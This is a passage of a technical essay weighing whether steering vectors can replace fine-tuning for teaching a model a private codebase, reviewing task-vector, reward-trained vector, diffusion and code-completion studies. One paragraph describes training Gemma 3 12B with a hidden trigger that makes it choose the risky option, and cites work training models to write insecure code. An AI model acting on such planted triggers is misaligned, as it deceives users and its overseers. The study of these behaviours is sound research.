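But these patches change the model's weights. All of the results include matrices, and in the dictionary test even the vector part went into a weight matrix instead of being added to the activations. The dictionary results therefore support Goedecke's guess that knowledge has to go into the weights, although the patch is computed from recorded activations using least squares, without gradient training. It's also unclear how far the method would scale, since accuracy was already falling at 32 entries and a dictionary entry is simpler than a function signature.

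The patched model also did much worse when a question used a different template from the ones used to compute the patch, which Mazzawi and colleagues describe as overfitting to the structure of the prompt. This would be a serious flaw for an engineer, who won't ask about `close_invoice` in the same words every time. The patch also lost two fifths of the accuracy on capitals, which is odd because Gemma knows many of them. Function vectors in larger models brought out this kind of knowledge quite well, so more flexible changes evidently don't always work better.

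### Mappings that run both ways

Most task-vector experiments use one-way mappings, such as country to capital. These are easy for a fixed vector because every query needs the same operation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests mappings that run both ways at once, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", and explains why one vector should fail on them.

If a task vector is a combination of the examples it came from, as the paper conjectures, injecting it is like showing the model a single blended example, with input x̄ and output ȳ. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a model that has seen only this example predicts, for a new input x,

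prediction = ȳ (x̄ · x)

The product x̄ · x is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ and the mapping is rank-one. If it sends x to y and y back to x, both are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the mapping twice multiplies x by c². This has to give x again, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. A rank-one mapping therefore can't swap two arbitrary vectors.

The experiment used Llama-7B, with ten examples for each task:

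| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Both ways, examples in prompt | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
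| "Go" and "gone" | 82% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The first row is the clearest example. The vector works when all the questions go in the same direction. When the two directions are mixed, the model answers perfectly with examples in the prompt but is right only about half the time with the vector. Its errors are usually the correct letter in the wrong case. The last two rows are exceptions, which the theory predicts if you accept that an antonym is something like a word with its sign reversed.

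Other rows are less convincing because the model often failed on the mixture even with examples in the prompt. It scored 52% on present and past tense. The antonym result also has a simpler explanation. English has a single familiar idea of an opposite, so the model may use one procedure for antonyms in both directions but need two to translate into French and back. If so, the vector fails on translation because there is no single procedure for it to trigger, and the rank of the mapping matters less. Either explanation would make a codebase vector less likely to work.

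Using more vectors helps a little. When the experimenters put a separate task vector at every arrow in a prompt with four examples, Llama-13B got 72.5% of the two-way questions right, compared with 70.4% for one vector and 67.2% for the examples alone.

People ask about many of the relations in a codebase in both directions. An engineer may want to know which functions `close_invoice` calls or which functions call it, and which file defines a function or which functions a file defines. A vector that conveyed only that two functions are related, and not which one calls the other, would not distinguish the functions that `close_invoice` calls from those that call it.

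### Fixed, linear and nonlinear shifts compared

In May 2026, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared fixed and input-dependent shifts directly. They used Llama-3.1-8B and eight text classification benchmarks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The context to replace was a set of 30 labelled examples. They ran 256 queries with and without these examples, recorded the last layer's activation at the last token, and looked for the best way to predict the difference from h, the activation without the examples. They tried three forms:

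- a fixed vector, which is the mean difference, so that h′ = h + c;
- a linear mapping, h′ = h + Mh, fitted by least squares with a penalty on large entries;
- a small neural network with two layers, trained by gradient descent.

| What the model had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% |
| Fixed vector | 55.7% |
| Linear mapping | 75.2% |
| Two-layer network | 77.7% |
| Sixteen-layer network | 79.4% |
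| The 30 examples in the prompt | 82.7% |

The model did worse with the fixed vector than with no vector. The vector is added at the last layer, where the contradiction about the swapped functions applies, so it can only change each label's score by an amount that is the same for every query. That could correct a model that outputs "positive" too often, but it can't help the model tell one review from another. The linear mapping recovered more than half of the improvement that the examples gave.

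Kwon and colleagues conclude that the shift has to depend on the query. This seems right for the last layer, but their own results show that the claim is too strong for earlier layers. On the same benchmarks, Hendel and colleagues' task-vector method scored 70.8%, which is 15 points above the fixed vector at the last layer and less than 5 points below the linear mapping. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the task-vector method used labelled examples to choose the best layer for each benchmark. Still, the 15-point gap is large, and the most likely reason for it is that the later layers turn one vector into a different change for each query.

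The linear mapping is also much bigger than a vector. Kwon and colleagues fitted theirs to only 256 queries, so its rank is at most 256, and two thin matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total could store it. That is still 512 times as many entries as the fixed vector has.

Longer answers are harder. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.3% with no examples and 49.7% with examples in the prompt. The best linear mapping, fitted and applied at every position of the answer, reached only 28.6%. A mapping fitted to the first token alone but applied at every position lowered accuracy to 1.6%. So the right change depends on the position in the answer as well as on the question, and a reply about what breaks when `close_invoice` stops raising an error might run to hundreds of tokens.

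### Running out of room among known tasks

An earlier idea was to build a codebase vector by adding up directions for conventions the model has already learned. A theorem by Yan and colleagues suggests why such a sum couldn't also carry facts about the codebase.

They train small transformers on sequences, each generated by a hidden task. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of a loaded die, and the model has to work out from the rolls how the die is loaded. They define a die's task vector as the average activation for that die minus the average for all the dice. With three familiar dice, these vectors sum to zero and so lie in a plane. But a new six-sided die can be loaded in five independent ways, because the six probabilities must add up to 1. Can the model represent any new die by a point in or near that plane?

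Within a five-dimensional neighbourhood of a starting die, you can pick at least 100,000 dice that are all at least a tenth of the neighbourhood's radius apart. Each one requires a different prediction, so each needs its own activation. A disc of radius M holds at most (1 + 2M/Δ)² points that are at least Δ apart, so fitting 100,000 points means Δ can be no more than about M/158. The later layers would then have to turn tiny differences between activations into clearly different predictions. If they can't, some of the activations have to lie outside the plane.

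The theorem makes this precise. Let d be the number of independent ways in which the right prediction can vary, and k the number of dimensions that the task vectors span. Then somewhere in the neighbourhood, the activation's distance from the task vectors' subspace is at least

(c − error)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

L limits how much the predictions can change when the activation changes, and "error" is the largest gap between the model's predictions and the correct ones. The constants c and C depend on the neighbourhood. The theorem also assumes that the activations stay within a bounded region, and that after a long enough context they depend only on the task and the current token. When d is much larger than k, the second term almost disappears and the activations have to leave the subspace, but when d is only slightly larger, the whole expression can be negative, in which case the theorem doesn't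 show that they leave it.

In the trained models, the activations for unfamiliar tasks left the task vectors' subspace, and went further from it than the theorem requires. When the models had trained on enough different tasks, these activations were nearly at right angles to the task vectors. For the dice, removing the part of the activation in the task vectors' subspace eliminated all of the model's gain from context on familiar dice, but only 12% of the gain on unfamiliar ones. Removing the part in a different small subspace eliminated 4% of the gain on familiar dice and 96% on unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues saw the same geometry in most of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, using Todd and colleagues' word tasks and unnatural variants of them. They didn't test whether the geometry had a causal role in those models.

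For the billing system, k would be the number of known conventions in the sum, perhaps 30, and d would be the number of independent ways the answers about the code could have been different, which is surely far larger. So even a well-chosen mixture of familiar directions would probably lack most of the facts. A fitted vector could still point in a new direction, because the theorem describes where activations go when a model does well on new tasks and doesn't limit steering in general.

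It also applies to code only by analogy. After a question about `close_invoice`, the activation depends on the whole question, not just on the codebase and the last token, and ignoring the rest can leave most of the variation unexplained. Yan and colleagues found this when they trained a model on random characters with a long string of balanced brackets hidden among them, nested as they are in source code. Where the model had to match a bracket from much earlier, the task and the last few brackets explained almost none of the variation in its activations. Yan and colleagues conclude that task vectors, as they define them, don't exist for such data.

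### What carries over to a codebase

As with the swapped functions, questions about code often compete for the same answers. Suppose you ask for the return type of each of 300 functions, and the answers are `dict`, `bool`, `str` and `None`. A shift that acts equally on every question can make the model say `dict` more often, but it can't make the model say `dict` for one function and `bool` for the next unless the model already favored those answers. By contrast, a convention such as using one date library needs the same shift on nearly every prompt, which is probably why Rahman and colleagues could steer models between libraries with a single vector.

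For facts, everything depends on what the layers after the vector do with it. The construction with one unit per pair needs the facts in the weights, but the feed-forward blocks of Gemma and many other current models are gated, and gating offers another route. A gated block multiplies two versions of its input together, entry by entry. Leaving out the curved function that real blocks apply to one of them, the output is

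D[(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)]

where G, U and D are weight matrices (this U is not the one that produces the scores) and ⊙ stands for the entry-by-entry product. Put in x = q + v, with q for the question and v for the steering vector, and multiply out. Two of the terms mix them:

D[(Gq) ⊙ (Uv) + (Gv) ⊙ (Uq)]

For a fixed v, this is a matrix times q. So inside a gated block, a fixed vector acts partly like a change to the weights, and its effect depends on the question. You can't choose that matrix freely, because its 16.8 million entries depend only on the 4,096 numbers in v and on weights the model learned for other purposes. But 4,096 adjustable numbers might be enough to get a few hundred answers right, if training could find suitable values.

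This possibility favours fitted vectors over extracted ones. Gradient training can search for a v whose mixed terms happen to give the right answers. An extracted vector is an average of recorded differences, meant to reproduce the typical effect of the code, and there is no reason to expect its mixed terms to carry information about the arguments of `close_invoice`.

A vector with its own position in front of the text can more easily serve different questions. Each attention head that attends to it adds a fixed value to the residual stream, scaled by an attention weight that depends on the question. For the swapped functions, one head could push towards `void_invoice` when the question is about payment, and another could push towards `close_invoice` when the question is about cancelling. With several heads in each of 32 layers, there are hundreds of heads that can respond differently to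 different questions. But each of the crammed vectors of Kuratov and colleagues had to produce only one fixed sequence of tokens. Engineers ask questions in any order and any wording, and the dictionary patches already failed when only the wording changed.

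## Where steering vectors match fine-tuning and where they fall short

Several groups have trained steering vectors and model weights on the same task and compared the scores. The vectors do almost as well as full fine-tuning on some tasks, but worse on the ones that look more like learning a codebase.

### Vectors trained by reward

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to solve maths problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and a script gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it has the right answer in a box and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely.

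They did this in three ways: changing all the weights, training a rank-4 LoRA, or freezing the weights and training one steering vector per layer. The last option has the same form as Goedecke's "very large" codebase vector. They used two sets of problems, GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths), and tested on 500 problems from each. In this table, each model trained and took its test on the same set:

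| Problems | Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
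| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the full fine-tune's gain in every row, and in one they beat it. After training on GSM8K, three of the four models scored higher on the harder MATH problems with vectors than with a full fine-tune. Sinii and colleagues think training so few parameters helps prevent overfitting. On GSM8K itself, three models scored lower with vectors than with a full fine-tune, and LoRA closed more than half of that gap. The researchers credit this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream.

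The low scores before training make the gains look larger than they are. Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.1% on GSM8K before training, but in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the same model solved 49.7% of these problems when given a few examples. So it could already do much of the maths, and part of the gain probably came just from learning to finish with an answer in a box.

### What the trained vectors do

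Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, ran similar training on a larger set of problems, tested the models on six maths benchmarks, and examined the vectors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 14.3% to 43.8% with full fine-tuning and to 42.9% with one vector per layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 11.7% to 26.4% with full fine-tuning and to 25.8% with the vectors.

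Some of this gain requires no training. The starting scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probability. When the untrained models always picked the most probable token instead, they scored 24.8% and 21.5%. This improvement equals about a third of the fine-tune's gain for Qwen and two thirds for Llama.

They also trained a vector at one layer at a time to see what each contributes. A vector at the last layer alone raised Qwen's score to 29.4%, which was about half of the full gain. It mainly made the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt without a vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the favoured opening word was "Step".

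The vector at the second-to-last layer works mostly through the feed-forward block. It also makes "To" more likely, along with words like "calculations" in place of "solution", which may stop the model from ending its reasoning too early. Vectors in the middle layers did best when used alone, reaching about 40% for Qwen, but they are harder to explain.

The word "To" contains no mathematics, so the last-layer vector must mainly be getting the model to use skills it already has. The middle-layer vectors probably do the same, though the evidence for that is less direct.

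Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a codebase vector when a new version of the model comes out. The results varied widely. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned version perform worse than it did with no vectors.

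### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already produces some of the time. It would not teach a model the arguments of `close_invoice` unless the model happened to guess them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given text, so it can teach arguments the model would never guess. If steering vectors can only bring out existing abilities, they should be a better substitute for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning.

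In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with fine-tuning on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They used nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four were trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and one was trained both ways.

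For each pair, they built a hybrid:

1. Sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. Fit a steering vector for each type, which makes the base model write what the reasoning model would have written at points where the two disagree.
3. Let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever they disagree on the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a type, and add that type's vector to the base model.

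They then measured how much of the difference between the two original models the hybrid made up:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Averaged over three sets of maths problems, recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. The clearest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which solved about 69% of GSM8K problems. Both kinds of training raised that to about 97%. The hybrid reached 95.5% for the reinforcement learning model and only 78.4% for the imitation model.

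The hybrid's performance depends on both the vectors and how they are chosen. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. When the type of reasoning was chosen at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%, and with random vectors the hybrid did worse than the base model. The method therefore needs a small collection of vectors and a second model to choose among them, rather than one fixed vector. It would take far too much computation to be a practical substitute for that second model, although the reinforcement learning hybrids needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of their tokens.

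Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that recovery after imitation might instead be low because they failed to find good vectors. Recovery after imitation was higher for larger base models, which fits their explanation if those models already know more of these methods.

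In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a more specific reason why a vector can fail. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They used the subtraction recipe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to extract a vector from the tokens shortly before backtracking in a text. Adding this vector to a reasoning model trained from Llama-3.1-8B by imitation made that model backtrack more, but adding it to Llama-3.1-8B itself never did, even though the vector came from that model's activations.

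The base model already had the direction, but its later layers didn't turn it into backtracking until fine-tuning changed the weights. Venhoff and colleagues had tested the same two models, and their hybrid recovered essentially none of the difference. A vector from the billing system could fail in the same way. The activations might contain a clear direction for "`close_invoice` raises an error here", but adding it might do nothing if the later layers don't have the code's keys and values to attend to.

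### Image and video generators

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of fixed shifts as a replacement for fine-tuning. It covers transformers that turn random noise into an image or a video over several dozen steps. Other groups had already used reinforcement learning to improve eight of these models at tasks such as drawing legible text, putting the right objects in a scene, or making pictures that people like.

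Meral and colleagues froze each original model and fitted steering vectors to make its predictions match those of the improved version. The vectors are the same for every prompt, but they differ between layers, between early and late steps, and across other settings. For one image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), there are 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they replace.

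They compared these fitted vectors with averaged ones, made by subtracting the original model's activations from the improved model's and taking the mean. The last two columns show how much of the improvement in the reward each kind of vector recovered:

| Model | What the reward measures | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, second version | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
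| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Right objects in the scene | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video), all weights tuned | Visual reasoning tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The fitted vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the gains from fine-tuning for the six image models, two of which had to follow the details of each prompt closely. They also reproduced side effects of the training, such as duller colours and less variety. When Meral and colleagues trained vectors on SD3.5-M directly with the reward, starting from zero, the gains were 104.6% of those from fine-tuning for legible text and 103.6% for human preference.

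Fixed vectors fitted to the LoRAs for preference and legible text removed 87% and 69% of the prediction error, respectively. Vectors fitted to random LoRAs that changed the model's predictions by a similar amount removed only 44% and 33%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to produce changes that are unusually easy to imitate with a fixed shift.

However, the prompt contained everything specific to each picture. If someone asks for a shop sign that reads "OPEN LATE", the vectors only have to make the model better at drawing words given in the prompt. The type-prediction experiments had the same limitation, since the program was always in the prompt. The original image model also had some of the ability already. After failing to draw a scene correctly in three attempts, it succeeded on a fourth 14.9% of the time.

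### Why averaging falls short

Goedecke proposed extracting a codebase vector, but in these experiments, extracted vectors did far worse than fitted ones. The gap depended on the task. Averaging recovered 59% to 79% of the gains in human preference, which depend a lot on overall style. For legible text and the right objects, where the correct result is different for every prompt, it recovered only 21.5% and 12.2%.

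The averaged vectors for preference on SD3.5-M pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Lengthening them to match the fitted vectors raised their gain from 67% to 87% of the fitted vectors' gain. For legible text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors along the averaged ones, the remainder kept 96% of the gain.

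The typical change in the activations isn't necessarily the one that improves the output, which adds to the earlier doubts about extracting a vector from a codebase.

The vectors for legible text kept their full gain when fitted on only 64 different training prompts. Starting the fit from zero or from the averaged vectors led to nearly the same gain, but the two results had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. Quite different vectors could also work equally well in the experiments on codenames for cities.

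Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with code in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. They added extracted vectors to a model's activations during supervised fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so any benefit had to end up in the weights. The vectors represented the difference between the reference answer and the answer the model would have written. The method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to as much as 64.1%, but lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 47.0% to about 46%. They say that in code generation, the direction towards the reference solution can conflict with the direction towards code that passes the tests.

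### How one shift has different effects

If the image vectors contain nothing about the prompt, the frozen model has to turn the same shift into a different change for each picture. In SD3.5-M, most of this happens when the image tokens attend to the text tokens. Meral and colleagues left the vectors on but had the image tokens attend to the keys and values the text tokens would have had without steering. This preserved only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in preference.

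The mathematics for one attention head is simple. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text and the rest to other parts of the image. Shift every text key by the same vector δ, and leave everything else alone. The new share m′ satisfies

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

where q is the image token's query and d is the number of dimensions in the head. The factor on the right depends on q, so it differs from one image token to the next. If m is 50% and q·δ/√d is 1 for some token, that token's share rises to 73%. If it is −1 for another token, the share falls to 27%.

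This effect requires shifting only some tokens. If every key moves by the same δ, all the matches change equally and the attention stays the same. Adding the vector to every token in a language model would therefore mostly remove the effect, although normalisation and position encoding can make the shift differ between keys. But the vector also shifts the queries, which can strengthen some matches more than others.

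*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes training Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option when a trigger appears in the prompt and the safe option when it doesn't. With a trained fixed vector added to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was there, the model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. When the experimenters restored the last token's original attention queries at every layer, the trigger no longer affected the model's choice. The vector seems to work by changing those queries so that the last token attends to the trigger when it is present.

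So a fixed vector can produce opposite answers to two prompts, as the billing system's swapped functions require. But this vector had to distinguish only two cases, and the prompt contained the trigger that distinguished them.

### Teaching a model a new face

The image study also includes a test with new content. DreamBooth is a supervised fine-tuning method that uses a few pictures to teach an image model to draw a particular subject. The user can then put a made-up word in a prompt to get that subject in a new scene.

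Meral and colleagues invented six people, so that the model couldn't have been trained on them, and generated ten pictures of each. They trained a DreamBooth LoRA for each person on FLUX.1-dev, then tried to reproduce its effect with steering vectors and with a smaller LoRA that had the same number of parameters as the vectors. They used a face-recognition model to measure how closely the faces in new pictures resembled the person.

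The vectors recovered between 68% and 83% of the original LoRA's gain in resemblance, depending on the person, and the smaller LoRA recovered between 81% and 91%. The smaller LoRA did better for all six people, by 8 to 14 percentage points. For four subjects from public DreamBooth models, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain, and the smaller LoRA recovered 94% to 100%. The original image model couldn't draw these four subjects, but it might already have contained some information about them.

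After reinforcement learning, there was no detectable difference between vectors and a LoRA of the same size for the image models tested and one of the two video models. For the other video model, the vectors did better. So the vectors fell behind only when the model had to learn a new subject. Both methods had the same number of parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain that gap. The likely reason is that a LoRA's change depends on its input.

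The vectors reproduced the overall appearance but lost details, such as the painted face of a toy cat or the thorns on a cactus character. In some pictures of the invented people, the hair and general look were close but the face was someone else's. Similar errors would matter in code because, as with the crammed passages, an argument that is nearly right is still wrong.

But 68% to 83% is high for a person who wasn't in the model's training data. It rules out the strictest version of the elicitation view, that a vector can add nothing new. One explanation is that a new face is largely a combination of familiar features, such as a wide jaw and grey hair, and a vector can specify the combination. Much of a private codebase is also made of familiar parts, but the model hasn't learned which ones the company combined, or in what order.

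### A hidden fact that fits in a vector

DreamBooth differs from the reinforcement learning experiments both in using supervised training and in teaching something new. The experiments on out-of-context reasoning help separate these differences, because they also use supervised training but the model has to learn a link to something it already knows.

In the city task, Gemma 3 12B trained on distances and directions between real cities and a hidden city identified only by a codename. To pass the test, the model had to name the hidden city and answer other questions about it. In another task, the training data showed inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model had to describe the function, for example as 3x + 2.

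The experimenters trained a LoRA at a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions lay almost exactly along one line, even though a LoRA can add something different at every token. They then extracted that direction and used it as a steering vector in place of the LoRA. On the function task, it matched the LoRA at early layers, though less consistently. A steering vector fitted from scratch worked as well as the LoRA or better.

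The restriction to one layer seems to have helped with this kind of fact. LoRAs at every layer almost completely failed these two tests, probably because they overfitted the training data. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this comparison of LoRAs and single vectors to two trained behaviours, writing insecure code and getting the user to say a particular word.

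These results are the best evidence against the idea that facts need a weight update. A supervised LoRA gave the model a fact it had not learned before, and a vector could do the same. But these facts are very small. If the hidden city could be any of 10,000, identifying it takes about 13 bits, and specifying the function 3x + 2 takes two small numbers. Each vector also held just one such fact, and the model's other answers about the city came from what it had already learned about the real one.

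So whether a vector can replace training doesn't seem to depend on the training method. Vectors do well after supervised training if the new fact points to a concept the model already has, and lose details if it doesn't. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* offers much the same explanation as a loose hypothesis, that training finds an existing representation of the concept and steers the model towards it.

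Some facts about the billing system are like this. If the team's own date helper is a thin wrapper around a well-known library, a vector could make the model treat the helper as that library, which would supply most of the information needed to use it. The arguments of `close_invoice` are different, because no well-known function takes the same ones. A vector would have to specify them piece by piece, as it did with the invented faces, and get every piece right.

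None of these experiments put more than one new fact or face into a set of vectors. In the city and function tasks, the experimenters also added the fitted vector only at the tokens of the codename, an advantage a codebase vector wouldn't have. Doing the same for the billing system would mean fitting a separate vector for each of 300 function names, about 1.2 million numbers at one layer, and having the software add the right one whenever a name appears. That would be a lookup table of vectors rather than a steering vector. It might work for a question about `close_invoice`, but if an engineer asked which function cancels an invoice, the software wouldn't add the vector because the question doesn't contain the function's name.

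## What fine-tuning on a codebase achieves, and whether it must be full

Goedecke gives no source for his footnote about companies' disappointing results from fine-tuning on their code, but researchers who favour such training have described a similar situation. In *SERA* (January 2026), Shen, Tormoen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI argue that open models should have an advantage on private code because companies can train them on it, but that cost and complexity had kept the advantage "theoretical".

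The published experiments are more encouraging than the footnote, but most of the gains are modest. Most of the experiments also let the model access the code during testing, so they don't show how much of it fine-tuning has stored in the weights.

### Completing a company's code

The best-controlled evidence comes from code completion, where a model finishes a line or two that a programmer has started. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, used the public Java projects of two organisations, Apache and Spring. They hid the last 3 to 50 tokens of code that a developer had added to a method, and counted a completion as right only if it matched the hidden code exactly. They tested on each developer's 500 most recent examples and trained only on older ones.

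They gave three models extra training on the organisation's code. These are the average scores for the 20 developers on whom they tested all three:

| Model | What they trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small (60 million weights) | All weights | 26.8% | 33.2% |
| T5 large (750 million) | All weights | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | LoRA with 40 million parameters | 46.5% | 50.3% |

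The T5 results matter most for a private codebase, because Giagnorio and colleagues trained those models from scratch and kept the organisation's code out of the original training data. To test whether any extra training would help as much, they also trained T5 small on the same number of additional examples from other organisations' projects. It reached only 28.9%, so about two thirds of the gain from training on the organisation's code came from that code being the organisation's own.

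The Code Llama result shows how easily a company could misjudge such a project. The downloaded model scored only 17.3%, largely because it kept writing more methods after finishing the one it was asked for. Training it on 10,000 examples from unrelated projects taught it to stop in the right place, which raised the score to the 46.5% in the table. A company that compared the downloaded model with one tuned on its own code would have seen a gain of 33 points, 29 of them unrelated to its code.

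The gains also varied a lot between developers. T5 small went from 28.8% to 70.0% for one Apache developer, while the median gain among the Apache developers who benefited was 4 points. Giagnorio and colleagues found that the developers with the largest gains from training on their own past code had written a lot of project-specific boilerplate. In one example, the tuned model correctly predicted that a method for fetching a column should call `readProperty`, as similar methods in the project did, while the untuned model's prediction was wrong.

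This is mostly knowledge of conventions, with some names. The prompt always included the rest of the method, and nobody asked the model what a function elsewhere in the project does. Renting a GPU to tune T5 small cost only $0.75 to $4.53, and the tuned model did about as well as an untuned T5 large, which is more than ten times its size.

### Training an agent on one repository

Shen and colleagues attempted something closer to an engineer's daily work. They gave Qwen 3-32B, an open model, a full fine-tune as a coding agent for a single repository. The training data consisted of work traces, which are complete records of a stronger model (the teacher) reasoning, opening files, running commands and editing code. They produced the traces like this:

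1. Pick a function at random and tell the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, chosen from a list of 51, whether or not it does.
2. Record the teacher as it explores the repository and makes a change.
3. Have the teacher describe the change as a pull request, the note that programmers attach to a proposed edit.
4. Start the teacher afresh with only this description, and record it trying to make the same change.
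5. Compare the two changes line by line, and keep the second trace if it contains at least half of the lines in the first change.

None of these steps needs a test suite or a bug report written by a person, so the method would work on the billing system. Shen and colleagues used 8,000 traces per repository, from both attempts, at a cost of about $1,300.

They measured the results on real problems from three repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked by hand. The context limit, which is 32,000 or 64,000 tokens here, covers everything the agent reads and writes while it works on a problem:

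| Repository | Trained on its traces, 32K | Trained on general traces, 32K | Teacher, 32K | Trained on its traces, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | – | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Comparing against a model trained on general traces isolates the value of the repository's own data. Training on Django's traces added 6.6 points over that model, even though the general set was larger, with 10,000 traces. Sympy's gain of 2.2 points is less certain, because the scores in the table come from whichever way of filtering the traces did best on each repository. Without a filter, the Sympy model scored 46.7%, lower than the general model. Shen and colleagues put little confidence in the claim that their models match the teacher, since the error bars overlap.

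With a 64K context limit, the teacher beat the specialised models on all three repositories. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training the specialised models on only 32K of context. Another possible reason is that an agent with more context can read more of the code, so having the code in its weights helps less.

The agent could open any file during the test, so the training only had to teach it where to look and how the project does things. Some other results suggest that traces mostly teach a way of working. On general data, traces that failed the line-by-line comparison were as useful as those that passed. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept its actions, the trained model's score on the whole benchmark fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, about the same as Qwen's 24.4% without this training.

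*Hybrid-Gym* (2026), which trains coding agents on several kinds of task, supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, training on the repositories used in the evaluation did not inflate the gains. This is in tension with the Django result, but the two projects used different training tasks, and a benefit that appears with one kind of data may not appear with another.

Django, Sympy and Sphinx are also public, so Qwen's original training data probably included them. Shen and colleagues say they haven't verified the method on truly private code because they have no test problems for such code.

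### Why the source text alone is poor training data

The obvious way to fine-tune a model on the billing system is to continue its original next-token training on the source files. This teaches the model to continue those files, for example by writing the right arguments after `def close_invoice(`. But an engineer who asks in English how to close an invoice gives the model a very different sequence of tokens to continue.

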